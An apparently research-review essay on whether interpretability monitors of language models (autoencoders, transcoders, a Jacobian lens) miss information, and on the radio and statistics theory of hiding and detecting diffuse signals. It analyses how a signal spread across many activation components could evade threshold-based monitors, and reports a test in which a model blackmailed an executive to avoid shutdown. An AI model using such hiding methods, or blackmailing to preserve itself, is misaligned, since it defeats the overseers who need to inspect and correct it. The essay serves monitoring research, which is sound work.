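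Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each kind of error separately to find out what the nonlinear error contains. The autoencoder for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These small gaps suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could capture. A slower, more careful method of choosing features for each activation reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so poor feature selection is not the main cause of that error.

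Later layers of the model use both kinds of error. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction makes the model worse at predicting the next token. When Engels and colleagues added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, the model recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to the size of the error. But this result is an average over ordinary text, and it doesn't show whether the useful information was in a few missing features or in thousands of faint ones.

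### Comparing the errors with random ones

In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that autoencoder errors, which he called "pathological", raised a model's loss more than random errors of the same length did. According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up work on GPT-2 found that this gap disappeared when the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activations.

The choice matters because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose they vary only within 100 of 4,096 dimensions, and later layers respond only to those 100. A random error of length 1 has on average 2.4% of its squared length in those dimensions, so the part that affects later layers has a length of only about 0.16. An error of the same length along the difference between two activations lies entirely within the 100 dimensions, so it disturbs the model about six times as much, whatever it contains.

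To judge whether autoencoder errors could hide decisions, it is fairer to compare them with real activations than with arbitrary noise, because any signal the model uses must lie in directions that later layers respond to. This comparison removes the reason to think that the errors contain something unusually powerful. The errors still aren't harmless, since moving an activation towards a different one changes what the model is processing. The comparison with arbitrary noise remains useful as a warning against treating the errors like rounding errors.

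### Features that are active on many tokens

A dense feature is a single dictionary entry that is active on more than a tenth of all tokens, so it is not a diffuse signal. Dense features matter here because people tend to dismiss them. They can look like training failures because autoencoders are supposed to learn features that are rarely active, and the texts that activate dense features have little obvious in common.

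In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a sparse autoencoder creates its dense features. They took an autoencoder for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions covered by its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. These results, which were the same for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 features, show that the cause lies in the model's activations.

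Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A feature's strength can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to describe a quantity that goes both up and down. Sun and colleagues sorted dense features by function:

- Position features track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence.
- Context-binding features track which of a passage's main topics is current.
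- Nullspace features lie in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, and some of them adjust how confident the model's predictions are.
- Alphabet features raise or lower the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter.
- Meaningful-word features track parts of speech.
- Principal-component features rebuild the directions in which activations vary most.

The context-binding features would be hard for any monitor with fixed labels to describe. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one member of a pair and asked a language model to judge which topic the resulting text favoured. For the pairs that worked best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same passage, but 53% to 80% when the examples came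 from other passages. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might still have one abstract meaning that nobody has recognised.

Nullspace features can affect the output without favouring any particular word. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before computing the logits, so a large component that the unembedding matrix ignores shrinks everything else. Suppose the useful part has length 3 and the ignored part, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so rescaling it to 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the ignored part, the useful part would have length 1 after rescaling, a gap of 2 logits between two words would grow to 3.3, and the probability of the leading word would rise from 88% to 97%.

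Sun and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma. Deleting one pair of nullspace features made the model's predictions more confident, but the effect was much weaker when the researchers kept the rescaling factor fixed. A tool that ranks components by how strongly they promote or suppress individual words would put such a feature near the bottom, even though it is not small.

### Influence from error nodes

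Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much an attribution graph depends on error nodes, which represent the part of the model's computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce. The completeness score is the average share of a node's inputs that comes from features or the prompt's tokens, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. For one example prompt, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61, so error nodes supplied 20% of the weighted inputs but were the starting point for 39% of the influence on the output.

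The replacement score is lower because losses multiply along a path. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% after two steps. Transcoders that handle each layer separately need longer paths, averaging 3.7 steps against 2.3 in one comparison. On the example prompt, their completeness was almost as high, at 0.78, but their replacement score was only 0.37.

Pruning then discards more. For another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues counted the pruned nodes as errors and recalculated completeness at several thresholds:

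| Pruning threshold | Nodes displayed | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores measure influence, but not whether the missing part would change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing every MLP in a small 18-layer model with the transcoder's prediction of its output, without adding the errors back. Although the average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, the model's top prediction changed on half of the prompts. It would probably change less often on typical prompts, because the test used only prompts on which the original model was less than 80% confident. The errors also compound, since each layer receives input already altered by errors in earlier layers.

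Graphs of active features also leave out features whose inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and subjects suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The model can answer a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but inactive features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

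### The capacity of the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens leaves out much more than an autoencoder does, since its active word directions account for at most a tenth of an activation's variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, about 25 of these directions are active at a typical token in the middle and later layers, but almost none are active in the first third of the layers.

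Twenty-five active words represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many were among the lens's top 25 words at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared somewhere in the middle and later layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model seemed to represent the category through many of its members.

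To see what lies outside the word directions, Gurnee and colleagues examined the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. Excluding features that simply produce the next token, at most about 15% of a layer's features lined up with a small set of word directions. The others mostly handled syntax and bookkeeping. For example, one tracked the loop variable in code that counts down, and another tracked the first digit of a page range in a citation. Most of what the lens leaves out therefore seems to be information that a model needs for handling text but would rarely need to mention.

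### Swapping the two components of a concept

Gurnee and colleagues then asked how much each part of a concept matters. They recorded the model's activation just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into an inside component, its best approximation using 16 word directions, and an outside component, everything else. The inside component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

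In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. The researchers tried to swap the chosen item for another, using only one component at a time, and counted a success if the new item rose into the model's top five words. Swaps using the inside component succeeded on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside component.

This comparison favours the inside component in two ways. Word directions are defined by their effect on a model's output, so it is unsurprising that they control its answers. The researchers also scaled both components to the same length before measuring the 59% and 5%, although in the model the inside component is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

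The inside component may also matter more at its natural size. In the layers where the lens works best, the next MLP amplifies word directions about ten times as strongly as random directions. With a gain of 10, an inside component of length 0.25 produces an output of 2.5, while an outside component of length 0.97 with a gain of 1 produces 0.97. This calculation is rough because Gurnee and colleagues measured the gain for one direction at a time, and an MLP responds differently to combinations.

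A second experiment tested concepts that the model uses but doesn't output. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the animal as a spider. Exchanging the word directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, Gurnee and colleagues estimated each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it, and split each estimate as before. This time the inside component accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. The table shows how often each exchange worked in the two experiments.

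| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Inside component | 59% | 61% |
| Outside component | 5% | 28% |
| Outside component, with the concept's inside part kept fixed | 0% | 6% |

A monitor that ranked components by variance would have discarded the small part that contributed most to the model's output. Variance is thus a poor guide to importance, and low variance alone doesn't justify discarding a component.

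In the last two rows, the outside component changed 28% of the answers to two-step questions, but only 6% when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new concept into the word directions. This result is more reassuring, because it means that information from the discarded part usually had to enter the part that the lens displays before it could change the answer to these questions.

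One possible flaw in the two-step result is that the direction for "France" might resemble the one for "Paris", so that exchanging the country would also partly exchange the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared exchanging the unspoken concept with exchanging the answer. Exchanging the concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

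The evidence from another model is weaker. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, describes a partial replication on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. Exchanging word directions had a weak effect on which item the model named. On two-step questions, exchanging the answer worked better throughout than exchanging the unspoken concept, so the flaw might be real in that model. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate, although the reviewer thinks mistakes in the replication or a less capable model could explain this. The reviewer still accepts that models store intermediate results in directions that the lens can partly read. The replication didn't include the comparison of inside and outside components.

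### Tasks that do not need the displayed words

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for decisions that bypass the word directions. In one experiment, they swapped the word directions for "Spanish" and "French" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so its presence did not show that the model was using it.

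Line breaks are a clearer case of a decision made outside the readout. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. Yet numbers were almost absent from the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line length directly, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Results were similar across eleven passages.

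In a broader experiment on fourteen tasks, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active word directions at every token across a band of layers, but kept the directions for any words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores for translation, summaries, analogies and general-knowledge questions fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Scores for sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text stayed at or near normal.

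Some decisions therefore don't need the strongest words that this monitor displays. The experiment can't show that these decisions rely only on the discarded part, because deleting ten directions typically leaves about fifteen others active. It also can't show that the information they use is diffuse, because a model might judge sentiment from a single strong feature that doesn't match any word direction.

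Deleting the word directions did much less damage on arithmetic word problems when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

Some calculations seem to begin outside the word directions and enter them later. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in order. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. But replacing the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently used some other representation of those numbers. In an attribution graph built from word directions, most of the influence on the output likewise came from the remainder that those directions don't capture.

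### Ordinary reasons for unseen content

Some concepts have usable directions in the model but are missing from the lens only because its dictionary has no entries for names that consist of several tokens. To extend the dictionary, Gurnee and colleagues built directions for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the model's activations just before each word would appear, then adjusting for what those activations had in common. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the new direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German", but swapping the directions for the first fragments of the two names did not.

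The same explanation may apply to numbers. When the researchers swapped one country for another in simple factual questions, the answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 cases. When they swapped number words, it changed in none of 48 cases. Either the model handles small numbers outside the word directions, or its directions for numbers don't match the tokens that name them. These possibilities are hard to tell apart without a better dictionary, and neither requires a signal spread below every threshold.

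None of these results shows a model deliberately hiding information. Researchers built the autoencoders, the transcoders and the lens after the models had finished training, so training had not rewarded the models for hiding anything from these tools. Most of the identified content that the tools miss has a routine use, such as tracking position, grammar or line length.

In one safety test, the displayed part contained relevant information that the model had not written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. While the model was still reading the prompt, the lens displayed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model represented the scenario as artificial. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for such words, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points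 out that the deletion may also have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, which alone could have changed its behaviour. A few case studies can't establish how often the lens misses such information.

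## Reading and detecting a signal spread below every threshold

The argument's third premise is that practical tests would miss a signal in the part the monitor discards. Radio engineers have long studied how to hide and detect such signals, since a transmission can be too faint to notice at any one frequency and still be easy for its intended receiver to read. Their theory and the statistics of weak signals show how strong a signal must be for each kind of monitor to detect it.

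### Spread-spectrum radio

An ordinary radio transmitter puts its power into a narrow band of frequencies, where anyone scanning the dial can find it. A spread-spectrum transmitter uses a much wider band than its message needs. In *Theory of Spread-Spectrum Communications*, Pickholtz, Schilling and Milstein (1982) also require the transmitter to spread the signal with a code that doesn't depend on the message, and the receiver to recover the message using the same code, in step with the transmitter. The code is usually pseudorandom, meaning it looks random but anyone who knows the rule can regenerate it.

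In the simplest version, the message is a single bit $d$, equal to +1 or −1, and the code is a sequence $s_1, \dots, s_N$ of +1s and −1s. In time slot $i$ the transmitter sends $a\,d\,s_i$, where $a$ is a small amplitude, and the receiver picks up $x_i = a\,d\,s_i + z_i$, where $z_i$ is noise. The receiver multiplies each $x_i$ by the matching $s_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\sum_i s_i x_i = N a d + \sum_i s_i z_i.$$

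Because $s_i^2 = 1$, the message terms now add coherently, so their sum grows in proportion to $N$, while the noise terms add incoherently, so their sum typically grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. A reader that uses a signal's known pattern to add up its components in this way is called a matched filter. Adding up the $x_i$ without the code recovers almost none of the message, because the signs in the code make the message terms cancel.

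Scholtz (1982), in *The Origins of Spread-Spectrum Communications*, dates the matched filter to work on radar pulses in the mid-1940s. That work showed that in white noise, which has the same strength in every component and is independent from one component to the next, the best possible detection depends only on the ratio of the signal's energy to the noise level, not on the signal's shape. Engineers could therefore choose a shape that was hard to jam or intercept. In 1938, the Swiss engineer Gustav Guanella filed a patent for a radar whose signal combined many frequencies, each with a small part of the total energy.

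In the 1950s, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a radio system on these principles. Its receiver generated the same pseudorandom sequence as the transmitter. According to Ward's *The NOMAC and Rake Systems*, this gave up to 17 decibels of protection against jamming, a factor of about 50. The original design was supposed to give 23 decibels, a factor of 200. To get the rest, the engineers had to deal with copies of the signal that arrived late after taking longer paths, so they added a receiver called Rake, which adapted its matched filter to the paths the signal had taken. A receiver can therefore cope with a channel that distorts the code if it can adjust to the distortion.

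Processing gain is the factor by which a matched filter improves the ratio of signal power to interference power. Pickholtz and colleagues derive it for a jammer that has a fixed total energy $E_J$ and doesn't know the code. If the jammer adds $J_i$ in slot $i$, the filter's output includes $\sum_i s_i J_i$. For a random code, this sum has mean zero and variance $\sum_i J_i^2 = E_J$, however the jammer divides its energy among the slots. The signal contributes $Na$, and its energy is $E = Na^2$, so the ratio at the output is

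$$\frac{(Na)^2}{E_J} = N \cdot \frac{E}{E_J}.$$

So the processing gain is $N$, the number of slots per bit. With 200 slots and a jammer with nine times the signal's energy, the receiver misreads fewer than one bit in 100,000.

Spreading brings no such advantage against white noise, because every additional slot adds noise. The receiver reads a spread signal exactly as well as a concentrated signal of the same energy. But spreading makes the signal harder for others to notice, and Scholtz lists a low probability of interception among the main attributes of these systems.

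### One signal and three tests

Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 components of a model's internal state. At baseline, when no hidden signal is present, each component is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A hidden signal adds 0.1 to some components and subtracts 0.1 from the others, following a code that the monitor doesn't have. The signal's energy is $10{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 100$, about 1% of the noise energy.

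A max test raises an alarm when any single component exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be near the largest value that noise alone would produce. The chance that one noise value exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$, so $N$ components produce about $N e^{-t^2/2}$ such values. Setting this number to one gives

$$t = \sqrt{2 \ln N} = \sqrt{2 \times 9.21} \approx 4.3.$$

At this threshold, which applies to both positive and negative values, noise alone triggers an alarm in 16% of observations. With the signal present, a component crosses the threshold when its noise reaches 4.2 instead of 4.3 in one direction, or 4.4 in the other. This raises the alarm rate only to 17%, so an alarm is almost no evidence of a signal.

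An energy test raises an alarm when the sum of squares over all components is too large. The square of a standard normal variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so at baseline the sum has mean 10,000 and standard deviation $\sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 141$. The signal adds 100 to the sum on average, a shift of $100/141 \approx 0.7$ standard deviations. If the alarm threshold is set to give false alarms in 5% of baseline observations, the test detects the signal in only about 18% of the observations that contain it.

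A matched filter divides $\sum_i s_i x_i$ by $\sqrt{N} = 100$, so the noise in its output has standard deviation 1. The signal contributes $0.1 \times 10{,}000 / 100 = 10$, which is ten standard deviations, so anyone who has the code can read it and will practically never mistake +1 for −1.

Raising the amplitude from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the signal's energy to 900 and shifts the energy test by $900/141 \approx 6.4$ standard deviations. An alarm set at three standard deviations would then miss about one signal in a thousand. The matched filter's reading rises to 30, but the max test still raises an alarm in only 29% of observations. The table also shows the effect of putting the original energy of 100 into one component of size 10.

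| Test | 0.1 in every component | 0.3 in every component | 10 in one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max test at 4.3 (alarm rate without a signal: 16%) | 17% | 29% | almost 100% |
| Energy test, shift in standard deviations | 0.7 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Matched filter, reading in standard deviations | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Spreading the signal hides it from the max test but does not affect the energy test, which depends only on total energy. The energy test misses the 0.1 signal because its total energy is too low, and would also miss a signal with the same energy in a single component.

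A signal of amplitude $a$ in every component shifts the matched filter's output by $a\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations and the energy test's by $a^2\sqrt{N/2}$. With 10,000 components, the matched filter reaches three standard deviations at an amplitude of 0.03, while the energy test needs about 0.21. Between these amplitudes, a reader with the code can use a signal that the energy test would probably miss. The ratio between the two amplitudes grows with the number of components. With a million components, the amplitudes are 0.003 and about 0.065.

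Without information about the code, no test can close this gap from a single observation. If every sign in the code is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the best possible test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data with a signal divided by their probability without one. The mean square of this ratio at baseline is $\cosh(a^2)^N \approx e^{Na^4/2}$, which is 1.65 for the running example. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test must therefore add up to at least 0.6, compared with 1 for guessing. So the third premise is correct for a monitor that lacks the code and observes a signal this weak only once. Such a monitor can do better with many observations, though uncertainty about the baseline makes detection harder.

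### Signals in only some of the components

A hidden signal need not use every component. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, analyse a signal that shifts an unknown fraction $\varepsilon$ of $n$ components by the same amount $\mu$. One of their examples is covert radio that uses a few frequencies and keeps changing them. In this sparse-mixture model, each component follows

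$$X_i \sim (1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1) + \varepsilon\,N(\mu,1),$$

where $N(m,1)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1. To see what happens as $n$ grows, they write

$$\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r\ln n}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means the signal affects fewer components, and a larger $r$ means it shifts each one further. When $r$ is below 1, $\mu$ is below the max test's threshold of $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

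The mathematician Yuri Ingster found a sharp limit on detection in this model. For $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, the limit is

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34, \\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

The curve $\rho^*(\beta)$ is the detection boundary. As $n$ grows, the best test's total error rate falls to zero if $r$ is above the curve, and every test becomes no better than guessing if $r$ is below it.

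The formula comes from counting how many components exceed a level $\sqrt{2q\ln n}$, for some $q$ between $r$ and 1. Ignoring factors that grow only like powers of $\ln n$, the steps are as follows:

1. Noise alone pushes about $n^{1-q}$ components over the level, and this count typically varies by $n^{(1-q)/2}$.
2. The signal affects $n^{1-\beta}$ components, and each of them exceeds the level with probability $n^{-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$.
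3. Divided by the noise's variation, the number of additional components is $n$ to the power $\tfrac{1+q}{2} - \beta - (\sqrt q - \sqrt r)^2$. The signal stands out if this exponent is positive.
4. The exponent is largest at $q = 4r$, where it equals $r - (\beta - \tfrac12)$. This gives the first line of the formula.
5. If $r$ is above 1/4, then $4r$ is above 1, where noise produces almost no values to compare with. The best choice is then $q = 1$, which gives the second line.

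Since $q = 4r$ corresponds to a level of $2\mu$, a weak signal is easiest to detect by counting the components that exceed twice its size. Suppose 1,000 components out of a million have mean 2. About 22,750 components exceed 2 by chance, and the signal adds 477, which is 3.2 standard deviations. Only about 32 exceed 4 by chance, and the signal adds 23, which is 4.0 standard deviations. The evidence is the unusual number of moderately large values, and no single value is convincing.

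A monitor doesn't know $\mu$ in advance, so it doesn't know which level to use. Higher criticism solves this by trying them all. The idea goes back to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students, in which a young researcher runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the number of significant results with the number that chance predicts, and Donoho and Jin take the largest such discrepancy over many significance levels:

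1. For each component, compute the p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a value at least as large.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$.
3. Compute

$$\text{HC} = \max_{1 \le i \le n/2} \frac{\sqrt n\,\left(i/n - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1-p_{(i)}\right)}}.$$

4. Raise an alarm if the result is too large.

They prove that higher criticism detects a signal everywhere above the boundary, without knowing $\beta$ or $r$. The max test's boundary is $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ for every $\beta$, so it matches higher criticism when $\beta$ is at least 3/4 but does worse below that. The same is true of the most common procedure for controlling false discoveries, which lists components while limiting the expected share of false ones. It can be possible to detect that a signal is present even when nobody can tell which components carry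 it.

In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) say the method is meant for evidence that is "diffuse, individually very weak" but substantial in total. They recommend leaving out p-values below $1/n$, since these often cause false alarms. The alarm level for a 1% false-alarm rate then stays close to 4.0 for 1,000 to 125,000 components. Sorting takes the most computation, but it is fast even for millions of values.

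### Dense signals

When a signal affects more than about $\sqrt n$ components, $\beta$ is below 1/2 and much smaller shifts become detectable. Arias-Castro and Wang (2015), in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, write the shift as $n^s$ and allow it to go up or down, as in the running example. They study counts instead of normally distributed values, but the boundary is the same for both:

$$s = \frac{\beta}{2} - \frac14.$$

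The energy test explains this formula. Each of the $n^{1-\beta}$ signal components adds $n^{2s}$ to the sum of squares, whose noise is about $n^{1/2}$. The signal stands out when $1 - \beta + 2s$ is greater than $\tfrac12$, which rearranges to the formula. For a signal in every component, $\beta$ is 0 and the critical amplitude is $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 components that is 0.1, so the weaker signal in the running example is at the boundary and the stronger one is well above it.

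Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives*, work out which test is nearly optimal for each number of affected components. Their results are for large $n$, but with $n = 10{,}000$ they give a rough guide:

| Affected components | With 10,000 components | Nearly optimal tests |
|---|---|---|
| More than $n^{1/2}$ | More than 100 | Energy test |
| Between $n^{1/4}$ and $n^{1/2}$ | 10 to 100 | Higher criticism |
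| Fewer than $n^{1/4}$ | Fewer than 10 | Max test, higher criticism |

The max test does better at the bottom of the table, where the signal is one large component. The energy test can detect that component only if its size is of the order of $n^{1/4}$, which is 10 here, while the max test needs a size of about 4.3. Attribution methods and sparse autoencoders look for a few strong components, so ranking and thresholding suit their purpose.

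*Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes in its review of the theory that higher criticism also works for dense signals. In the running example with an amplitude of 0.3, noise alone pushes about 1,336 of the 10,000 components beyond ±1.5, and the signal raises this number to about 1,510. The increase is 5.1 standard deviations, a little less than the energy test's 6.4 but enough to raise an alarm. In simulations with a million components, Arias-Castro and Wang found that a sum-of-squares test and higher criticism both performed close to the theoretical limit for dense signals, while the max test had hardly any power.

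These guarantees concern very large $n$, and convergence to them can be slow. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected excess at the best level for a signal with $\beta = 0.5$ and $r = 0.05$, which is above the boundary. It was only 1.6 standard deviations with a million components and 2.3 with ten billion, less than the 2.5 that higher criticism typically reaches on noise alone. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) uses higher criticism to detect a watermark, a faint statistical trace left across many words of generated text. The method is optimal in theory for that watermark, but in experiments it also seemed to approach the optimum slowly.

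A top-k list or a fixed cut-off works like a max test, so it is the wrong test for a dense signal. Such a monitor can show nothing unusual even when 10,000 components have all shifted by 0.3. A second monitor could detect the shift by summing the squares of the same activations, which takes almost no extra computation, so the limitation does not apply to monitoring in general. However, this energy test can't show which components changed or what the change means.

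The choice of components also matters. Arias-Castro and colleagues extend their results to signals that combine a few patterns from a known dictionary, provided that most of the patterns are weakly correlated. The monitor first computes the match between the data and every pattern, using a bank of matched filters, and then applies higher criticism to the results. In a language model, the monitor could score an activation against every direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and test the full set of scores, including those the autoencoder would set to zero. But learned dictionaries often contain groups of similar features, so the correlation condition may hold only roughly.

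### The network as a radio

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) compares the residual stream to a wide radio band in which each component sends and receives on its own frequencies. In this comparison, earlier layers are the transmitter, later layers are the receiver, and a frequency is a direction in activation space. A neuron that computes a weighted sum of the stream works like a matched filter, and its weights are the code. The noise is everything else the model is computing at the same time.

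Other computation can behave much like radio noise to a reader of one direction. *Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (2026) describes a system that ties each of several codes to its own random pattern, then stores the codes on top of one another. When the system retrieves one code, the others remain as interference, and their combined energy can exceed that of the retrieved code. But the random patterns scatter this interference over many dimensions, so little of it falls along any one direction that a later layer reads. In the running example, the noise likewise has 100 times the signal's energy, but only about one ten-thousandth of the noise energy reaches the matched filter.

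The comparison is also less exact because the residual stream's activity is far from white. A monitor that knows the baseline can divide each component by its usual variation before testing, which makes hiding harder. Suppose half of the 10,000 components had noise of only 0.1 instead of 1. A shift of 0.1 in those components would then be as large as their noise, and the energy test's result would move by about 36 standard deviations instead of 0.7. To stay hidden, a signal would have to be weaker in the less noisy components.

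Later layers also don't read the signal purely linearly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that when a model represents features as overlapping directions, the interference between two features is just their dot product. When the model applies nonlinear functions to them, there is much more interference, in ways researchers don't fully understand. The matched filter's reading of 10 therefore applies to one linear step, and it could get better or worse over several layers.

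The biggest difference from a spread-spectrum radio link is secrecy. The radio link is hard to intercept because the eavesdropper doesn't have the code. In a model, the layers that write a hidden signal and the layers that read it must both use the code, which can only be in the model's weights or activations, even if a developer planted the signal. A monitor with full access to the model therefore has access to the code. An outside auditor who sees only the model's answers is in a much worse position than the eavesdropper, because the auditor has neither the weights nor the activations.

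Sending the code along with the message doesn't keep it secret from such a monitor either. Scholtz describes early systems that transmitted pure noise on one channel and the same noise multiplied by the message on another, so that the receiver could recover the message by comparing the two. The pair of neurons in the earlier encryption example works the same way. These systems don't protect against an opponent who can read both channels, as a monitor of the whole residual stream would.

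### Finding the code in the weights

Access to the code helps only if the monitor can pick it out from everything else in the weights. A monitor with a list of $M$ candidate codes could run a matched filter for each of them. The largest reading from noise would then be about $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, which is 5.3 for a million candidates and 7.4 for a trillion. The weaker signal in the running example gives a reading of 10, so the monitor could detect it even with a very long list, provided the list includes the right code or a close match.

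Trying all $2^{10{,}000}$ possible codes would be useless even with unlimited computing time. The code that fits best copies the sign of each component, so its reading is $\sum_i |x_i| / \sqrt N$, which is about 80 without any signal. The hidden signal raises this by 0.4, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is no better than the energy test. The advantage comes from using the weights to shorten the list of codes to try.

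The simplest list contains the direction that each neuron reads. The model already computes these matches as the inputs to its neurons. For a model with half a million neurons, the threshold would be about 5.1. Checking this list would catch a diffuse signal that a single neuron reads, but the model might instead divide the reading among many neurons that each match the code only slightly.

Wang looks for likely senders and receivers using the weights alone. If $W$ is the matrix through which a component writes to the residual stream and $R$ is the matrix through which a later one reads, their coupling is

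$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, this is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction that one writes and the direction that the other reads. GPT-2 small has about 620 million eligible pairs of neurons. Chance alone would give about 14 pairs with a coupling of at least 0.2, but Wang found 140,927. Computing the full map, which also includes attention heads, took 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card. For Pythia-6.9B, which has 130 billion candidate pairs, it took 11 minutes.

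Searching the weights is therefore feasible at this scale, but the map shows which channels are possible, not which ones the model uses for a particular decision. Wang found that strongly coupled neurons tend to have correlated activations on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is evidence that the model uses these channels in general, but it doesn't show what passes between the neurons.

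The published map also has the same weakness as the monitors it might replace. Wang uses a standard procedure for controlling false discoveries to decide which connections to draw, and it kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections between attention heads in GPT-2 small. Procedures of this type share the max test's detection boundary, so the map could omit a channel made up of thousands of slightly raised couplings, even though the underlying data include every coupling. A pooled test of the underlying data, such as higher criticism, would be better suited to detecting such a channel.

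Pooling can find groups of heads that tests of single heads miss. The map grouped the heads of GPT-2 small into communities, one of which contained 30 heads, including all five already known to be responsible for copying repeated text. When Wang fixed the outputs of those five heads at their average values, the model lost 60.8% of its ability to copy a repeated random sequence. Fixing all 30 removed 94.7%, while fixing random groups of the same size removed a median of 1.9%. The other 25 heads had almost no effect individually. They may be backups for one another rather than carriers of a diffuse signal, but the group was still detectable from the weights.

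Pooling the couplings of all the heads also led to two directions in the residual stream that matter for copying. Deleting them from GPT-2 small removed 92.3% of the copying ability, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2%. But Wang already knew that copying depends on position, and chose these two from a list of ten because they were the most related to position. Someone searching for an unknown decision wouldn't have that hint. In the larger Pythia models, the deletion also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, so it hardly isolates copying there.

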